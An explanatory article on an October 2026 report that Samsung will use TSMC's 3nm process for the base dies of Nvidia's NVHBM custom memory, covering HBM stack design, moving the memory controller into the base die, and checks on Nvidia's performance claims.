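# Why Samsung turned to its foundry rival TSMC for Nvidia's HBM base dies in October 2026

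## The October 2026 report and the parts of a memory stack

On 18 October 2026 the Seoul Economic Daily, a South Korean business newspaper, reported that Samsung Electronics will use the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's 3-nanometre process for the base die of NVHBM, the custom memory that the AI chip designer Nvidia announced in August. The base die is the chip at the bottom of a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The newspaper cited unnamed industry sources. Reuters' *Samsung to use TSMC technology for Nvidia's next-generation memory chips* (2026) relayed the story the same day, with no statement from Samsung, Nvidia or TSMC about the choice of process.

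The news was surprising because Samsung owns a competitor of TSMC. A foundry manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC is the largest, and Samsung runs its own, Samsung Foundry, alongside its memory business. Lim's *Samsung Competes with TSMC for 17 Years* dates the race between the two to 2005. Samsung already makes base dies for HBM4, the generation now in volume production. When Samsung (2026) announced its first commercial HBM4 shipments in February, it credited joint work by its foundry and memory businesses for the product's quality. As late as July, Chen's *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon* (2026) described that base die as something TSMC and Intel could not copy.

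The trade press had given some warning. Jo (2024), in *Will Samsung team up with foundry rival TSMC?*, reported that Samsung had hinted in October 2024 that it might outsource a key component of its AI chips to TSMC, and called this surprising for a company known for its manufacturing independence. A month before the Seoul newspaper's story, Hsiao (2026), in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*, noted reports that Samsung would use TSMC alongside its own foundry. How much Samsung is conceding depends on what a base die does and how much of an HBM stack it makes up.

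### The stack from top to bottom

HBM is a kind of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which holds each bit as a small electric charge. A memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each wire. HBM is distinguished by having so many wires that it reaches very high bandwidth even at mediocre signalling speeds, as Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) point out in *Scaling the Memory Wall*. The HBM4 specification, published by the industry body JEDEC in April 2025, provides for 2,048 data wires per stack, each running at up to 8 gigabits per second. That comes to 16,384 gigabits, or about 2 terabytes, per second. Samsung rates its own HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits per second per wire, with room to go to 13, and its advertised maximum of 3.3 terabytes per second corresponds to the higher speed.

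While a language model is running, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay in HBM, and the AI processor rereads them for each new fragment of text. According to Patel and colleagues, the processor spends more of that time waiting for memory than calculating.

The upper part of the stack consists of core dies, the DRAM chips that hold the data. JEDEC allows 4, 8, 12 or 16 of them. Samsung sells 12-layer stacks with 24 to 36 gigabytes and plans 16-layer stacks with up to 48 gigabytes.

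Through-silicon vias join the layers. These metal-filled holes run vertically through a chip and carry power and signals to the chip above. A single chip can have thousands, as SK Hynix, Samsung's South Korean rival, explained when it announced a partnership with TSMC in April 2024. Every die except the topmost has them. The vias take up area that could otherwise hold data. According to Patel and colleagues, one of SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM chips stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 chip stores 0.16.

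The base die, also called the logic die, sits beneath the core dies and is the only layer connected to the outside. The vias end there and the wires to the processor begin there, so all commands, data and power pass through it. It also contains circuits for testing the stack. A fault in the base die is expensive because the manufacturer cannot replace the die once the core dies are bonded on top. Bonding causes losses even when all the chips are perfect. Patel and colleagues calculate that if each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, only about 92 percent of eight-layer stacks survive, and the share falls as stacks grow taller.

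The stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer, often of silicon, with very fine wiring. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, already needed more than 1,000 wires between each stack and the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board to carry in so little space. The stack also has to sit right at the processor's edge, because longer wires would add delay and use more energy. Space along that edge is scarce, so memory makers build upwards.

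TSMC sells this side-by-side assembly under the name CoWoS. SK Hynix, in its account of a TSMC symposium in April 2026, describes CoWoS as a key enabler for AI accelerators. TSMC can therefore assemble finished HBM stacks from any manufacturer, so the newspaper's claim of a "first" is fairly narrow. As Reuters relayed it, the arrangement would be Samsung's first work with TSMC on manufacturing HBM itself.

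### One read, from the processor to a cell and back

When a processor needs data that is not in the small, fast memories on its own chip, it sends the address to the memory controller, the circuit that turns such requests into timed commands for the DRAM. In standard HBM, built to the JEDEC specification, the controller is on the processor. NVHBM moves it into the base die, according to *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026).

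An HBM4 stack operates as 32 independent channels, each split into two pseudo-channels, so the 2,048 data wires form 64 groups of 32. Each group connects to several banks of memory cells, and each bank is a grid of rows and columns. The controller first works out the pseudo-channel, bank, row and column from the address, then queues the request. It may let a later request go first if that request needs a row that is already open, because opening a row takes time.

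When the request's turn comes, the controller issues an "activate" command for the row. The command leaves the processor through its PHY (physical interface), the circuits at the edge of a chip that send and receive signals. A PHY has to make the signals strong enough to cross the gap between chips and keep them in step with one another. The signals travel along the interposer to the base die, where a second PHY recovers the bits. The base die then routes the command to the right vias, which carry it up to the core die that contains the bank.

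To read a row of memory cells, a decoder raises the voltage on the word line, a wire that runs along the row. Each cell has a capacitor, which holds the charge, and a transistor, which acts as a switch. The transistors turn on, and each capacitor shares its charge with a bit line, the wire that serves its column. The voltage on the bit line shifts slightly, up for a one and down for a zero. A sense amplifier on each bit line detects the direction of the shift and pushes the line to a full one or zero. This also rewrites the cell, which the reading had drained.

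All of that takes something like 15 nanoseconds. The DRAM gives no signal when it has finished, so the controller has to count out a known delay. Then it sends a "read" command with the column address by the same route. The core die selects the sense amplifiers for those columns and sends their bits down the vias in a short burst. The base die's PHY drives them across the interposer, the processor's PHY captures them, and the controller matches them to the waiting request. Later a "precharge" command closes the row and readies the bit lines for the next one. Between requests the controller also has to order refreshes, since the charge in the cells leaks away within a fraction of a second.

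A read therefore crosses the base die in both directions, and a slow or noisy base die limits the whole stack however good the core dies are. The JEDEC standard defines the interface between processor and stack well enough that one controller can work with both HBM3 and HBM4. It does not prescribe the stack's manufacturing process, and it lets suppliers choose among four interface supply voltages between 0.7 and 0.9 volts. Three companies can thus sell HBM4 that meets the same specification but uses quite different base dies.

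### Why base dies left the DRAM production line

Up to HBM3E, memory makers designed their own base dies and built them on their DRAM lines, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025), which draws on the Korean newspaper Digital Daily. This made sense because they already had the factories and the base die did little more than pass signals along. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Leads Custom HBM4E Push with NVIDIA, Microsoft* (2025) describes HBM3E base dies as simple pass-throughs.

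A DRAM process is poorly suited to anything more demanding. Engineers tune it for dense capacitors and for transistors that leak almost no charge. Such transistors switch slowly, and the process offers only a few layers of wiring. Foundries tune their logic processes for fast switching and add many more wiring layers. According to TrendForce, DRAM processes use planar transistors, in which the gate that turns the current on and off lies flat on top of the channel. In a foundry's FinFET, the channel stands upright like a fin and the gate surrounds it on three sides, which controls the current better and allows faster switching at a lower voltage.

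The difference matters more in HBM4, which doubled the number of data wires from 1,024 to 2,048. Suppliers also raised the speed of each wire, in Samsung's case from at most 9.6 gigabits per second in HBM3E to 11.7. Each wire needs its own driver and receiver on the base die. At higher speeds each bit lasts a shorter time, so a signal that rises slowly or picks up noise from neighbouring wires is easier to misread. Engineers call this a signal integrity problem.

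Power is the other pressure. The power that goes into switching signals grows roughly as

P ∝ N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of wires, C the electrical capacitance of each, V the voltage and f the switching rate. Doubling the wires and raising their speed by 22 percent would multiply this power by about 2.4 if nothing else changed. Voltage is the best lever because it enters as a square. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) passes on a report that TSMC's base die for custom HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, will run at 0.75 volts instead of 0.8 after a move from a 12nm to a 3nm process. On the formula above, that small step alone saves about 12 percent.

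SK Hynix gave another reason in its 2024 announcement. A logic process fits more circuitry into the same area, so the base die can perform more functions. Custom HBM, whose base die is designed for one customer, depends on these added functions, which were unnecessary when base dies only passed signals along.

TrendForce cites an estimate by the Korean outlet Business Post that TSMC's dies could make up as much as 20 percent of SK Hynix's production costs for HBM4. Micron, the American supplier, decided to keep its HBM4 base die on a DRAM process because of cost, according to Digital Daily, and the newspaper's analysts warned that Micron could lose ground with customers such as Nvidia.

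For HBM4, that warning seems overstated. Micron said in its December 2025 earnings remarks that its HBM4, with a base die from its own factories, runs at over 11 gigabits per second, close to Samsung's figure. Micron began shipping it for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in March 2026 and, according to S&P Global (2026), reported yields ahead of expectations. These are a supplier's claims about its own product, and they omit power consumption, where a logic process should help most. Still, they suggest that a well-made base die on a DRAM process could meet this generation's demands. The case for logic processes is stronger for HBM4E and custom designs, and Hsiao reports that Micron has confirmed TSMC will manufacture its next base die.

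### Process names, and who makes what

Foundries name their processes after lengths, such as 12nm, 4nm or 3nm. The numbers once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but they are now trade names, and a smaller number means a newer generation with denser circuits. In TSMC's 3nm process, for example, neighbouring transistor gates are more than 40 nanometres apart. Companies also number their processes differently, so the names alone don't show how far Samsung's 4nm process is behind TSMC's 3nm.

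DRAM makers use letters to name their recent process generations, which run 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, so 1b is the fifth generation and 1c the sixth. All of them belong to the "10-nanometre class", in which the smallest features measure between 10 and 20 nanometres. Micron uses Greek letters instead, and its 1-beta and 1-gamma correspond roughly to 1b and 1c.

News stories also number the generations of HBM, which are easily confused with generations of DRAM process. HBM4 is the sixth generation of HBM and HBM4E the seventh, but the "sixth-generation DRAM technology" that Reuters says Nvidia wants for the core dies of NVHBM is the 1c process. 張 (2026) states this explicitly in *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程*, a Taiwanese account of the same Korean story, and adds that NVHBM builds on the seventh generation of HBM.

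Memory makers such as Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron design, mass-produce and sell their own DRAM, while a foundry manufactures chips that its customers design. A memory maker that buys base dies from a foundry still does most of the work on the HBM stack. In November 2024, the Asia Business Daily's *TSMC "Direct Production of HBM4 Base Die"* reported that TSMC forms the transistors, vias and wiring of the base die, while SK Hynix tests the wafers, assembles the stacks and tests them again. If Samsung adopts the same split for NVHBM, it will still make the core dies and build the stacks, and will buy only the base die from outside.

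In July, Wang (2026) observed in *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies* that the three suppliers took different approaches to HBM4. Samsung chose the newest process for both kinds of die. It had planned to use its own 4nm process for the base die since at least July 2024, when KED Global's *Samsung to mass-produce HBM4 on 4 nm foundry process* described the plan as a way to compete with SK Hynix and TSMC. SK Hynix was more cautious with its core dies, staying with 1b to limit the risk in mass production, according to its September 2025 announcement, carried by DIGITIMES. The most recent evidence on its base die is from the April 2026 symposium, where it showed HBM4 with a 12nm base die from TSMC, according to Korean press reports collected in DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration*.

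| Supplier | Core dies in HBM4 | Base die in HBM4 | Evidence for the base die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1c | Samsung Foundry, 4nm | Samsung, February 2026 |
| SK Hynix | 1b | TSMC, 12nm | DIGITIMES, April 2026 |
| Micron | 1b (1-beta) | Micron's own DRAM process | Micron, December 2025 |

Samsung's entry is the most reliable because the company publishes both process names itself. The 12nm figure in SK Hynix's row comes from press reports. SK Hynix's own account of the symposium mentions only "TSMC advanced logic", and other reports give different figures. In 2024, The Asia Business Daily expected 7nm, and in February 2026, The Nation's *Samsung wins 'world's first' battle in HBM4 race* gave 14nm. The 12nm figure is the most recent, and it also appears in TrendForce's March 2026 article.

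Micron has said that it designs and manufactures both the base die and the core dies of its HBM4 in-house. This contradicts an earlier Asia Business Daily article, *SK Hynix Does It Again... 'World's First' Mass Production of HBM4* (September 2025), which has TSMC making the base dies for both SK Hynix and Micron. Micron moves to TSMC for the next generation, HBM4E. It plans to increase HBM4E production during 2027, starting with a version that follows the JEDEC standard and adding customised ones later. SK Hynix was already buying from TSMC, and Samsung was the only one of the three with its own logic foundry.

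## How NVHBM moves the memory controller into the stack

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron build their HBM4 base dies differently, but all the dies depend on a memory controller on the processor. On 26 August 2026 Nvidia announced NVHBM, which puts Nvidia's own controller in the base die. The company presented it as an addition to NVLink Fusion, its programme for connecting other companies' processors to its networking and racks. Many of those processors are AI chips that cloud companies design for themselves, and Nvidia calls them XPUs.

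The DRAM part of the stack hardly changes. Weng classes NVHBM as an extension of existing custom HBM, with a new physical interface to go with the relocated controller. Speakers at a TSMC forum in November 2025 had already described custom HBM4E stacks, which keep standard HBM4E memory chips and change only the base die, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4, HBM4E*. The easier option is to keep the standard interface as well and add caches or other logic to the base die. Nvidia chose the harder option, which is to put the memory controller in the base die and connect it to the processor with a private link.

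### What moves, and what replaces the wide interface

The processor needs a controller and a PHY for every stack of standard HBM. In HBM4, that PHY handles more than 2,000 signal pins, the contacts for individual wires, in thirty-two channels of 64 bits each. In Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), the analyst Neil Shah describes this width as a drawback of standardisation. Different companies design the processor and the stack, so both must follow a public specification, which calls for a very large number of fairly slow wires.

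NVHBM moves the memory controller from the processor to the base die, along with the request queue, address decoding, timers and refresh scheduling. The processor also loses the large standard PHY. It keeps a much smaller PHY for the new link and presumably a little logic for sending requests and sorting the replies. The base die also gains the other end of the link, and it still has to feed the vias, distribute power and test the stack.

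A read now starts when the processor sends a request and an address across the interposer. The controller in the base die then sends the full sequence of DRAM commands up the vias and returns the data over the link. DRAM commands, including precharges and refreshes, stay inside the stack, whereas in standard HBM they all cross the interposer. Nvidia has not published the link's protocol, so the actual message format may differ from this description.

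Shah points out that once the DRAM commands stay inside the stack, the link no longer has to be a memory bus. Nvidia can therefore design it for speed. The link is serialised, so it sends bits one after another down a single fast wire instead of side by side on several slow ones. A standard stack with 2,048 data wires, each running at 16 gigabits per second, moves 32,768 gigabits per second. To carry the same amount, 1,024 wires would each have to run at 32 gigabits per second, and 512 wires at 64. Nvidia has not disclosed how many wires NVHBM uses or how fast they run.

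Most of the benefit comes at the processor's edge, where space is scarce. The chip designer Marvell has developed a similar link, and Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions* gives its density as 20 terabits per second per millimetre. At that density, the 32,768 gigabits per second in the example would need about 1.6 millimetres of edge, compared with an HBM stack's width of roughly a centimetre.

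Serialising adds a little delay to each read, because the sender has to line the bits up and the receiver has to sort them out again. A language model reads its weights in long, predictable streams, so the delay should matter less than the bandwidth, but Nvidia gives no latency figure.

The other drawback is that a processor with only the private link cannot use a standard HBM stack. If its designer wants more than one supplier, several memory makers have to offer stacks with the same link and controller. Nvidia promises a standard NVHBM implementation from multiple memory providers, and the reported request that all three memory makers use one TSMC process is part of the same effort.

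### A base die with real work to do

An HBM4E controller has to keep 64 pseudo-channels busy at once. For each one, it compares waiting requests with the open rows, tracks the timing of every bank, and buffers incoming and outgoing data. Many of these steps have to finish within about a nanosecond. A DRAM process is poorly suited to this because its transistors are slow and it has few layers of wiring.

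Space on the base die is also limited, because the die cannot extend far beyond the core dies above it without using up room on the interposer. The controller on a modern AI processor is built with some of the densest circuitry available, and it would be several times larger on a 12nm base die.

The private link raises the demands further. A bit lasts about 62 trillionths of a second at 16 gigabits per second, and about 16 trillionths at 64. The receiver has to sample each bit within that time, which is easier with faster transistors. According to Tom's Hardware, a base die on N3P, a version of TSMC's 3nm process, would have room for an HBM4E controller, a custom link and possibly some extra logic. Micron's in-house HBM4 base die has since shown that a DRAM process can handle the wiring of ordinary HBM4, which Tom's Hardware had described as close to impossible, but that die does not contain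 the controller.

TSMC also argues that logic processes save power. Its base dies for HBM4 and custom HBM4E run at 0.75 to 0.8 volts, compared with 1.1 volts for HBM3E, and TSMC claims they are up to twice as efficient as the older dies. The claim is plausible because switching power scales with the square of voltage, so the lower voltage alone would cut it to about 46–53% of its previous level.

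All of this favors an advanced logic process, but Samsung Foundry has those too. In July 2026 Koo Ja-heum, who heads technology development there, said that HBM5 would probably have to run about 50 percent faster than HBM4E. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Says It Will Apply a GAA-Based 2-Nanometer Process to HBM5* (2026) reported that Samsung planned to use its own 2nm process for that generation. So NVHBM's architecture explains why Nvidia would want something like a 3nm base die, but not why the die has to come from TSMC.

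Moving the controller from the processor, where it sits close to the cooling plate, to the base die makes it harder to cool. The base die is at the bottom of the stack, so most of the controller's heat has to rise through 12 or 16 layers of DRAM and the material that bonds them. Hot DRAM cells lose their charge faster and need more frequent refreshes. In ordinary server memory, the interval between refreshes halves above 85 degrees Celsius. A bank cannot serve reads while it refreshes, so a hot stack loses some bandwidth.

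NVHBM could raise or lower the heat under the DRAM. Moving the controller into the base die adds heat, while a more efficient link reduces it, and Nvidia has not said how much power the new die uses. GUC, a Taiwanese chip design company that works closely with TSMC, puts the power of an HBM4E PHY at 9 watts, up from 6 watts for HBM3E. That figure is for the PHY on the processor, but it gives a rough idea of the power needed to move 3 terabytes per second.

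Memory makers are working on the problem too. In February, Samsung said that hybrid bonding, which joins chips without the usual solder bumps, lowers the base die's temperature by 11 percent and the stack's resistance to heat flow by 20 percent (Im and Jeong, 2026). Less than three months after the debut of its HBM4E samples, the company showed a technology for HBM5 that draws heat away from the PHY, according to Herald Business' *DS division CTO Song Jae-hyeok holds tech briefing*. A TrendForce analyst told 郑 (2026), in *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM*, that power and heat were among the reasons some suppliers moved their base dies to logic processes with HBM4.

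### Nvidia's performance figures

Nvidia promises that NVHBM will deliver up to 30 percent more bandwidth per stack and 15 percent lower HBM power than standard HBM4E. In a technical blog post, Nvidia adds that the PHY and its supporting circuits take up to 67 percent less area on the processor.

These are a vendor's figures for a product that nobody outside the project can test. Counterpoint Research objects that Nvidia has disclosed no baseline and that HBM4E is not yet shipping. Shah thinks only the 67 percent figure follows from something outsiders can check, the pin count. They can check it only loosely, because Nvidia has not published the pin count for either end of its link. They can verify that the standard interface needs more than 2,000 pins, and that a serialised link with far fewer would need a much smaller PHY.

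Neither Nvidia's announcement nor its blog post mentions measuring NVHBM's performance, and the phrase "up to" suggests that the figures are design targets. But TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* says Nvidia measured the performance against HBM4E samples. Such samples did exist by then, since Samsung shipped its first in late May 2026 and SK Hynix followed around June.

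The missing baseline matters most for bandwidth, because HBM4E has no single speed. A stack with 2,048 data pins at 14 gigabits per second each delivers 2,048 × 14 ÷ 8 = 3,584 gigabytes per second, or about 3.6 terabytes. At 16 gigabits per second, it delivers about 4.1 terabytes. GUC assumed 12 gigabits per second in its 2025 comparison. Samsung advertised 16 at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026 (Mujtaba, 2026, *Samsung Unveils HBM4E Memory*).

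| Rate per pin in standard HBM4E | Standard stack | With 30 percent more |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Gb/s | 3.1 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| 14 Gb/s | 3.6 TB/s | 4.7 TB/s |
| 16 Gb/s | 4.1 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s |

NVHBM would be slightly slower than the standard HBM4E Samsung has already advertised if Nvidia's baseline is 12 gigabits per second, but much faster if the baseline is 16.

A faster link to the processor provides extra bandwidth only if the core dies can supply data fast enough, and the core dies in a custom stack are supposed to be standard ones. Those dies may be able to run faster than the standard interface allows, or Nvidia may be counting on faster DRAM. The reported requirement that suppliers use 1c DRAM for the core dies would fit the second explanation, though Nvidia has not confirmed it.

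Nvidia gives two figures for the space that NVHBM frees on the processor. It promises up to 25 percent more area for computing in the announcement and in a table in the blog post, but up to 30 percent more silicon on the main die "for compute or other features" further down in the same post. It does not explain the difference. It also mentions up to 80 percent more usable silicon "across the entire layout" from simpler wiring on the interposer, but does not define the layout.

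GUC's figures allow a rough check. It puts the area of an HBM4E PHY at 15 square millimetres, so a processor with eight stacks uses 120 square millimetres for PHYs. Cutting that by 67 percent saves about 80 square millimetres, a little under a tenth of the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure (858 square millimetres). The rest of the 25 percent would have to come from the controllers and other support circuits, or from letting the chip grow into space that the old interface occupied on the package, as Nvidia's blog post describes.

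**Power.** Nvidia says that the savings could make room for up to 15,000 additional XPUs in a 1-gigawatt data centre whose XPUs use 2,000 watts each. A gigawatt divided by 2,000 watts is 500,000 XPUs, so the gain is 3 percent. From this it is possible to work out how much of an XPU's power Nvidia attributes to memory. If 515,000 XPUs share the same gigawatt, each can use about 1,942 watts, or 58 watts less than before. If those 58 watts are 15 percent of the HBM power, then

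HBM power ≈ 58 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 390 watts

which is roughly a fifth of the XPU's 2,000 watts. That is a believable share for memory. The example does assume that the whole gigawatt goes to XPUs. A real data centre also has to power its cooling, networking and other processors, so it would hold fewer XPUs to begin with and the 3 percent would amount to fewer than 15,000.

Nvidia also does not say whether it counts the memory controller in "HBM power". The controller draws power on the processor in standard HBM and inside the stack in NVHBM, so a fair comparison has to include it in both cases or in neither.

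Nvidia claims that these gains together give 30 percent more end-to-end performance per XPU. Work limited entirely by memory bandwidth would run 30 percent faster with 30 percent more bandwidth, and the area freed for computing would not help. The speed of work limited by computation would depend on how the designer uses that area.

Filling that area with more of the same circuits would exceed the XPU's power budget. In Nvidia's example, everything except the memory uses about 1,600 watts, so adding a quarter more circuits would take about 400 watts, but NVHBM saves only 58. The designer could run more circuits at a lower speed and voltage, or use the space for on-chip memory, which draws less power. Either would help, but by less than the area figure suggests. So the 30 percent looks like a best case for tasks limited by memory, such as generating text with a large model.

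### The idea is older than NVHBM

Marvell announced much the same design in December 2024. Its press release, which TechPowerUp reproduced, describes faster, serialised connections between the processor and the base die, with HBM support logic moved onto the base die. Marvell claimed that the design would save up to 25 percent in silicon area and up to 70 percent in interface power, and allow up to 33 percent more HBM stacks per processor. All three memory makers supported the announcement, and Samsung executive Harry Yoon said the company looked forward to the collaboration.

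Marvell's area figure is the same as Nvidia's. Its 70 percent power saving covers only the interface, while Nvidia's 15 percent covers the whole of the HBM. If the XPU in Nvidia's example has eight stacks, each uses about 49 watts, and 15 percent of that is about 7 watts. Seventy percent of GUC's 9-watt PHY is about 6 watts. The two companies may well be describing savings of similar size, although the number of stacks is a guess and GUC's figure covers only one end of the connection.

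Samsung had reached similar results and was planning to offer this kind of base die well before Nvidia announced its own. In February 2026 Song Jae-hyeok, chief technology officer of Samsung's chip division, said that experiments with a die-to-die interface had reduced the number of connections and cut power consumption by more than half, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Accelerates Preparation of Next-Generation Products Including cHBM and zHBM*. Song added that Samsung was preparing to let the base die take over some of the GPU's work.

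Others had worked on parts of the idea. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues discussed how to move the controller off the processor and covered the custom HBM plans of companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%* compares NVHBM with AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a graphics card whose memory controllers are on separate small chips beside the main one. AMD connected those chips to ordinary graphics memory elsewhere on the card, whereas Nvidia puts the DRAM directly on top of the controller.

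Shah concedes that Nvidia has taken a real architectural step, but sees its advantage over Marvell in distribution. Nvidia has a named customer and a rack design that the finished chips plug into. Five days after the announcement, the chip designer MediaTek adopted NVLink Fusion and said it would offer the technology to its own XPU customers. This makes a large order for Samsung more likely. Unlike Marvell, which offered the memory makers a design, Nvidia also buys very large amounts of HBM for its own processors.

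### Which products will use NVHBM, and when

Nvidia has named Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design subsidiary, as the first partner to work with NVHBM, but has not named a product that will use it. Annapurna will also support NVLink Fusion in its Trainium AI chips, starting with Trainium4. Several outlets conflated the two statements. StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* puts Trainium4 "first in line", and Counterpoint Research also says the partnership begins with that chip. TechRadar and HotHardware noted that Amazon has not committed to using NVHBM in any specific chip. Annapurna's vice president, Nafea Bshara, referred only to "future AWS infrastructure designs".

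Nvidia says that NVHBM uses the same technology as its own "future GPUs". On the day of the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* reported that NVHBM would not replace standard HBM and that Nvidia was offering it only to its custom-chip partners. Nvidia's GPUs could therefore use the same base die technology before, alongside or after a partner's XPU.

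Press accounts disagree about which GPU will use NVHBM first. SamMobile (2026) wrote on 28 August that Nvidia had designed it for Rubin Ultra, which is due in 2027. *Saját NVHBM memóriát fejleszt az NVIDIA* (2026), a Hungarian article that HardverFokusz.hu published the day after the Seoul newspaper's story, names Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra. Neither outlet cites Nvidia for its claim, and HardverFokusz.hu is a minor site, so the article's later date does not show that it is right.

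Nvidia's own roadmap supports Feynman. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026) reports that at GTC in March 2026 the company listed HBM4E for Rubin Ultra and custom HBM for Feynman, which it plans for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* also describes a Rubin Ultra GPU with a terabyte of HBM4E. Another weakness of SamMobile's article is its prediction that Samsung would benefit from making the base die in-house, which is the opposite of what the Seoul Economic Daily reported in October.

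The manufacturing forecasts also fit Feynman, though they don't rule out a late version of Rubin Ultra. In August 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that Nvidia was developing its own 3nm base die, with small-batch trial production in the second half of 2027. TrendForce itself expected Nvidia to start with standard HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and move to custom HBM4E between the second half of 2027 and 2028. A base die still in trial production in late 2027 would come too late for the first Rubin Ultra systems.

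NVHBM, or a close relative of it, will probably reach Nvidia's GPUs with Feynman in 2028. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and a partner's XPU could still get it first. On the 2028 timetable, Samsung would have been choosing a process in October 2026 for a base die about a year from trial production.

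## Why Nvidia reportedly asked three suppliers to use one process

According to the Seoul Economic Daily's industry sources, Nvidia asked Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to use TSMC's 3nm process for the base dies of NVHBM and 1c DRAM for the core dies. The newspaper reports that Samsung reviewed the request internally and accepted it. Nvidia reportedly made the request because it wants its design to perform the same way whichever company sells the stack, and wants to spend less effort on testing.

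### The report and what has followed it

Everything known about the request comes from that one article. The Reuters story only relays it, and Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026) reprints the Reuters text. In *輝達一聲令下！三星破天荒首度當台積電客戶 3奈米製程成關鍵*, 張 and 黃 (2026), both writing for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, retell the Seoul story in more detail but add no new sources. The additional coverage therefore doesn't make the story more certain. 黃 also warns that the production schedule and order sizes still need confirmation.

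The retellings differ slightly on what Nvidia asked for. Reuters says Nvidia asked all three companies to use "TSMC's process" and applies the 3nm figure to Samsung's plans. 黃 says Nvidia asked all three to use 3nm. The difference probably comes from condensing the same Korean text, but Reuters' wording would also fit if Micron, for example, used a different generation of TSMC's process.

Nvidia reportedly approached three companies, but only Samsung seems to have had to change its plans much. SK Hynix was already considering TSMC's 3nm process for its HBM4E base dies, and observers expected it to stack 1c DRAM on them, according to a Chosun Daily report that TrendForce relayed earlier in 2026. Micron had already picked TSMC for its next base die. Samsung already used 1c core dies in HBM4, so the DRAM half of the request required no change. But Hwang Sang-jun, Samsung's head of memory development,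 had spoken of 4nm base dies from Samsung's own foundry for both HBM4 and HBM4E, though he may have meant only standard HBM4E.

As of early December 2026, none of the companies appears to have confirmed, denied or corrected the story. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*, summarises Samsung's 29 October call with investors about its third-quarter results at length and mentions neither NVHBM nor TSMC. On the call, Samsung praised its own 4nm base die for HBM4 and said the yield was among the best in its foundry's history. That is consistent with the newspaper's story, because Samsung reportedly plans to keep making standard HBM in-house. Samsung's silence is weak evidence in either direction, since suppliers rarely discuss a customer's unreleased product, but Samsung would have had some reason to correct a false story about its dependence on a competitor.

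The September reports that Hsiao described a looser arrangement, in which Samsung would use both its own foundry and TSMC. The October account fits this if Samsung divides the work by customer, with TSMC making Nvidia's base dies and Samsung Foundry making everyone else's. It fits less well if the September reports meant that both foundries would make the same die. People in the industry had evidently heard about Samsung's approach to TSMC by mid-September, but the same people may have talked to both sets of journalists, so the earlier account is not independent confirmation. SK Hynix was reportedly considering Intel alongside TSMC at the same time, and a request like Nvidia's would leave Intel making SK Hynix's base dies only for other customers.

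Samsung and TSMC had come close to making HBM together before. In September 2024, Korean newspapers, citing a TSMC executive, reported that the two companies were developing a version of HBM4 together. That November, Asia Business Daily's *Collaboration with Competitor TSMC* reported that Samsung had decided to make HBM with TSMC if a customer wanted it. Many in the industry thought this decision had broken a deadlock in Samsung's negotiations with Nvidia.

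Neither episode shows that TSMC manufactured any part of a Samsung stack, and Samsung later made the HBM4 base die itself. The Asia Business Daily explained in 2024 that before HBM4, TSMC only assembled its customers' memory with the processors. So the claim of a first seems correct for manufacturing, but it would be wrong for development, and Samsung had offered to work with TSMC two years earlier. 黃's headline claim that Samsung is a TSMC customer for the first time goes further than the article itself.

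### One design on two processes

According to the newspaper, whose explanation 張 reports most fully, HBM suppliers make their base dies in different ways, so Nvidia cannot be sure that products with the same design will perform alike. A common process would also reduce the work of validating each supplier's product separately.

Nvidia has bought HBM with different base dies for years, and HBM4 comes with three kinds. With standard HBM, these differences don't affect Nvidia's own circuits, because its controller is on the processor and Nvidia lays it out once, for one foundry. With the controller in the base die, Nvidia would need three versions of it if the suppliers used three processes.

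Engineers write most of a controller as code in a hardware description language. The code describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle and depends very little on who will manufacture the chip. Software then translates it into standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as logic gates and one-bit stores, which come from a library specific to one process. Other software places the cells on the chip and connects them with wires. The resulting layout has to meet the foundry's design rules, thousands of limits such as how narrow a wire may be and how close it may run to its neighbour. The foundry turns the finished layout into masks, the stencils through which it prints each layer.

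A second foundry uses different cells, wiring layers and rules, so it cannot manufacture the first foundry's layout, even if the layout is rescaled. The engineers have to go back to the code and redo every step that follows.

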